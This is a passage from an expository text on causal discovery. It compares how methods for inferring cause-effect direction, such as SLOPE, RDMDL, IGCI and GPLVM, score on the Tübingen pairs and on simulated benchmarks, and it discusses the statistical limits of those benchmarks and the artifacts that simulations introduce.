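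Some pairs are closely related. For example, seven come from the abalone data, where age affects length, diameter, height and four different weights. A method that gets one of these right will probably get the others right, so each counts as one seventh of a pair. Most comparisons also exclude pairs in which the cause or effect consists of several variables, which leaves 99.

### Accuracy and confidence

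Each method gives a pair a score, whose sign indicates the inferred direction and whose size indicates confidence. Researchers summarise these scores in three ways:

- Accuracy is the weighted share of pairs for which the method chooses the right direction.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a pair whose first variable is the cause gets a higher score than a pair whose second variable is the cause.
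- AUDRC (area under the decision rate curve) measures how accurate a method would be if it could abstain. We rank the pairs by confidence, calculate the accuracy for the most confident decision, the two most confident, and so on, and average the results.

Guessing gives about 50% on all three.

Suppose a method is right on three of four pairs, an accuracy of 75%. If its one mistake is its least confident decision, the running accuracies are 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, and the AUDRC is 94%. If the mistake is its most confident decision, the running accuracies are 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, and the AUDRC is 48%.

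None of these measures gives credit for rejecting both directions, even when a hidden common cause makes that the right response.

### Results on real and simulated pairs

In their 2016 comparison, Mooij and colleagues found the additive noise method among the best. On the real pairs, it had an accuracy of 63 ± 10% and an AUROC of 74 ± 5%. They wrote that statistically significant conclusions would require more data.

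Brogueira and Figueiredo compared 17 existing methods with four versions of their own, RDMDL. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. The last four columns give the AUROC on simulated pairs. In the "additive" set, the effect is a function of the cause, plus noise, and in the "multiplicative" set the noise multiplies the function. The "mixed" set combines four kinds of noise. The "random" set uses randomly generated curves and distributions, and adds measurement error to both variables.

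| Method | Approach | Real pairs, accuracy | Real pairs, AUROC | Additive | Multiplicative | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANM | Residual test | 60.4 | 61.9 | 52.8 | 63.5 | 48.7 | 49.1 |
| LOCI | Noise that varies with the cause | 61.5 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 71.4 | 82.7 |
| IGCI | Shape of the function | 60.9 | 69.8 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 78.0 | 32.2 |
| RECI | Smaller regression error | 70.5 | 76.4 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 94.8 | 45.2 |
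| SLOPE | MDL | 73.3 | 80.5 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 96.9 | 47.9 |
| LCUBE | MDL | 58.9 | 58.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 71.4 |
| RDMDL | MDL | 71.9 | 82.0 | 51.2 | 0.9 | 97.0 | 53.6 |
| COMIC | MDL with a neural network | 67 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 58 |
| GPI | Bayesian comparison | 68.7 | 68.1 | 79.2 | 85.7 | 72.2 | 88.3 |
| GPLVM | Bayesian model selection | – | 78 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 92 |

LOCI is Immer and colleagues' method, and GPLVM is the Gaussian process method that Dhir, Power and van der Wilk introduced in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*. The figures for COMIC and GPLVM come from earlier publications, so they are less directly comparable with the others. Tran and colleagues, who developed COMIC, also found that GPLVM performed best overall, with COMIC second, but GPLVM needed the most computing power of the methods they tried.

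The residual test does surprisingly badly on the additive pairs, which come from the kind of model it assumes. CAM, which also assumes additive noise, has an AUROC of 100% there, so the problem is probably in the software that Brogueira and Figueiredo used for the residual test, or in its settings. The test's AUROC on the real pairs is also 12 points below the 2016 figure. This row may therefore not show the best that residual tests can do.

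Results for LCUBE, an MDL score based on cubic splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces), also differ between publications. In *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes*, Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela (2025) report that it had a higher AUDRC on the Tübingen pairs than the leading methods they compared it with. When Brogueira and Figueiredo ran the original code, LCUBE's AUDRC was 70.1%, compared with 86.4% for SLOPE.

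Accuracy on simulated pairs is a poor predictor of accuracy on real ones. LCUBE is correct on all the additive and multiplicative pairs but barely better than guessing on the real pairs. SLOPE has the highest accuracy in the table on the real pairs but is wrong on 82% of the additive pairs. An AUROC near zero means that the method consistently picks the wrong direction, so its score contains information about the direction but has the wrong sign.

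LiNGAM, the method for linear models with non-Gaussian noise, has an AUROC of 30% on the real pairs, according to earlier results that Brogueira and Figueiredo cite. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 70%, which matches IGCI. Nothing in the theory of linear models justifies the reversal, so a respectable score on the benchmark doesn't by itself confirm the principle behind a method.

Preprocessing can produce reversals of this kind. Tran and colleagues found that IGCI worked very well with a Gaussian reference measure on the additive and multiplicative pairs, but on the Tübingen pairs it did better with a uniform one.

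### What the scores may be detecting

SLOPE's results are close to those of RECI, which has no penalty for complexity. RECI rescales the variables, fits a curve in each direction, and chooses the direction with the smaller average squared error. The two methods have similar AUROCs on the additive pairs (9.2% and 8.4%) and the mixed pairs (96.9% and 94.8%). On the real pairs, SLOPE's accuracy is less than three percentage points higher. Most of SLOPE's success may therefore come from comparing regression errors rather than from approximating Kolmogorov complexity.

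Brogueira and Figueiredo attribute this resemblance to the way most MDL methods describe the cause. SLOPE and LCUBE assume a uniform distribution, and COMIC assumes a Gaussian one, so the code length reflects almost nothing about the cause's actual distribution. For four methods, they tested how well the supposed cause's code length alone predicts the causal direction. The AUROC was between 49.0% and 55.6%, close to guessing. The methods must therefore rely almost entirely on the mechanism's code length to infer the direction.

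RDMDL instead describes the cause by measuring how quickly the number of bits per value rises as we record the variable more precisely. For a variable with a smooth distribution, each doubling of precision adds one bit. For age in whole years, extra precision adds no bits once the values are exact. RDMDL combines this rate with a level of precision that depends on the sample size and the spread of the data.

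This gives shorter codes to variables with few distinct values, which helps considerably on the Tübingen pairs because their causes tend to be more discrete than their effects. A typical pair would be age in years and length in fractions of a millimetre. But how finely a variable is recorded depends on the measurement, and age would still be a cause if it were recorded in days.

Brogueira and Figueiredo checked whether RDMDL was only detecting discreteness by repeating the test on pairs in which each variable had at least one distinct value for every three observations. RDMDL's AUROC was 84.5%, compared with 73% for the cause's code length alone, so discreteness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The check is partial, though, because a variable with 334 distinct values in 1,000 observations passes the filter and can still be much more discrete than its partner. The remaining pairs also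 carry only 39% of the benchmark's weight. If that is equivalent to 39 independent pairs, the margin of error on the AUROC is about 12 points.

We can use their breakdown of RDMDL's decisions to work out how accurate each part of the score is on its own:

| What we compare | Accuracy on the real pairs |
|---|---|
| Code lengths of the two supposed causes | 75.0% |
| Code lengths of the two mechanisms | 64.2% |
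| Both together | 71.9% |

The first comparison does at least as well as the full method, although it ignores how the two variables are related. As with CISC, shuffling the y-values would not change its answer. In theory, if one part favours the wrong direction, the other should usually favour the right one by a larger margin. Brogueira and Figueiredo looked for this pattern and did not find it. When the two parts of RDMDL disagreed, the total was right in only 58% of cases by weight.

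### How much a hundred pairs can show

With 100 independent pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. The weighting makes the margin larger, because related pairs provide less information than independent ones. If the benchmark is equivalent to 50 independent pairs, the margin is about 13 points. SLOPE's lead of 1.4 points over RDMDL is therefore too small to show which is better.

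Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise, because we can ignore the pairs on which they agree. But if they disagree on 20 of 100 pairs and one method is right on 14 of these, its accuracy is eight percentage points higher than the other's. Two equally good methods would still produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

Comparing more methods also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If 21 methods guessed independently on 100 pairs, the best would have about a 45% chance of reaching 60% accuracy or more. An accuracy of 60% is thus weak evidence for a method chosen as the best of many. Results above 70% are much harder to explain by luck, since the chance that any of the 21 would guess that well is below one in a thousand.

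Researchers have also used the same pairs for years, and they can see the scores while they choose priors, curves and rescaling methods. Such choices can change the scores considerably. For RDMDL, Brogueira and Figueiredo tried four standard rules for the width of a histogram's bars, which sets the precision at which the method describes the cause. The AUROC on the real pairs was 82.0% with their default rule and 74.7% to 76.3% with the others. They justify the default by its weaker assumptions about the distribution, but it also scores best on the main benchmark. On the additive pairs it scores worst, at 51.2% compared with 86.8% for the best rule.

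They excluded GPLVM from their own tests because it trains on the benchmark, and they advise caution about COMIC for the same reason. This objection seems too strong for COMIC, which fits its networks to the values of a single pair without using the label that gives the true direction. SLOPE also fits its curves without the label. A method would have an unfair advantage if it learned from the labels, or if its developers adjusted it until its answers matched the labels.

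### Clues in simulated data

Simulations avoid the shortage of data, since a computer can generate any number of pairs whose causal direction is known. But the generating program can introduce patterns that reveal the direction and that real data lack. For example, if Y = X + E and the noise E is independent of X, the variance of Y is the variance of X plus the variance of E. The variable with the smaller variance is then always the cause, so a test could find the direction just by comparing variances.

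In 2021, Alexander Reisach and colleagues showed that variances tend to increase from causes to effects in commonly used simulations, and that sorting variables by variance could perform about as well as established algorithms. In real data, variance depends on the units. Switching a length from metres to millimetres multiplies its variance by a million but doesn't change what causes what. Tran and colleagues therefore rescale both variables to the same variance before comparing directions.

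Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to causal order. Suppose we simulate a chain X → Y → Z, in which X has variance 1 and each later variable equals the one before it plus new noise with variance 1. The variances are 1, 2 and 3. Rescaling makes them all 1, but the correlation is still 0.71 between X and Y and 0.82 between Y and Z. Someone who knows that the simulation gives every variable the same amount of noise can tell from these correlations which end of the chain came first. This is useful on real data if the noise terms there also have equal variances, but otherwise the method is relying on an artifact of the simulation.

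A simulated test may also suit one method's assumptions. The additive and multiplicative pairs come from a collection published with bQCD, an MDL method that predicts quantiles. bQCD's AUROC is between 90.5% and 100% on the five sets in that collection, but 53.2% on the mixed pairs, which come from another group. Brogueira and Figueiredo point out that designers can match a method to simulated data more easily than to real data, and suggest this as a reason for RDMDL's weaker results on simulations.

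### Recovering whole graphs

Real benchmarks for graphs with more than two variables are scarce, so researchers often use simulated or partly simulated data. Steudel and colleagues, for example, experimented with passages of *Anna Karenina* that they had copied themselves, so they knew the causal graph.

The earlier example of rainfall, soil moisture and crop growth shows that recovery can depend strongly on sample size. Suppose the correlations given there are the true ones and all tests use the 5% level. The PC algorithm finds the right equivalence class only if it accepts that rainfall and crop growth are independent given soil moisture and detects the other dependences it tests.

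With 200 fields, the algorithm succeeds about 95% of the time. In nearly all the failures, the test falsely detects a dependence between rainfall and crop growth given soil moisture. With 30 fields, the test detects the dependence between soil moisture and crop growth given rainfall only about 40% of the time, so the algorithm can't succeed more often than that.

Larger graphs give the algorithm more chances to make an error. Ten variables form 45 pairs. If the algorithm decided correctly whether to join each pair 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all 45 right only 40% of the time. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a wrongly deleted line changes which tests the algorithm runs later. A graph with a high percentage of correct lines can therefore still contain several wrong causal conclusions.

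### Why no benchmark tests the definition itself

An MDL method may choose the wrong direction for a Tübingen pair for at least two reasons. The cause and the mechanism may share information, which would violate Janzing and Schölkopf's postulate. Or they may be independent, and the code may have missed a short description in the causal direction. To find out which, we would need the Kolmogorov complexities of the distributions, which no program can compute in general. Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a method may have found the direction from a clue such as discreteness.

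We can construct data for which we know the complexities almost exactly. In the earlier example with 1,000-bit strings, the distributions take about 2,000 bits to describe in the causal direction and 4,000 in the other. But we know this because we chose the cause and the mechanism independently, which is the assumption in question. If a program picked the right direction here, that would confirm our calculation, but it wouldn't show that real causes and mechanisms are independent.

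The rule also allows ties, as in the linear Gaussian case. A benchmark that requires a decision on every pair counts half the guesses on these ties as errors, although the rule favours neither direction.
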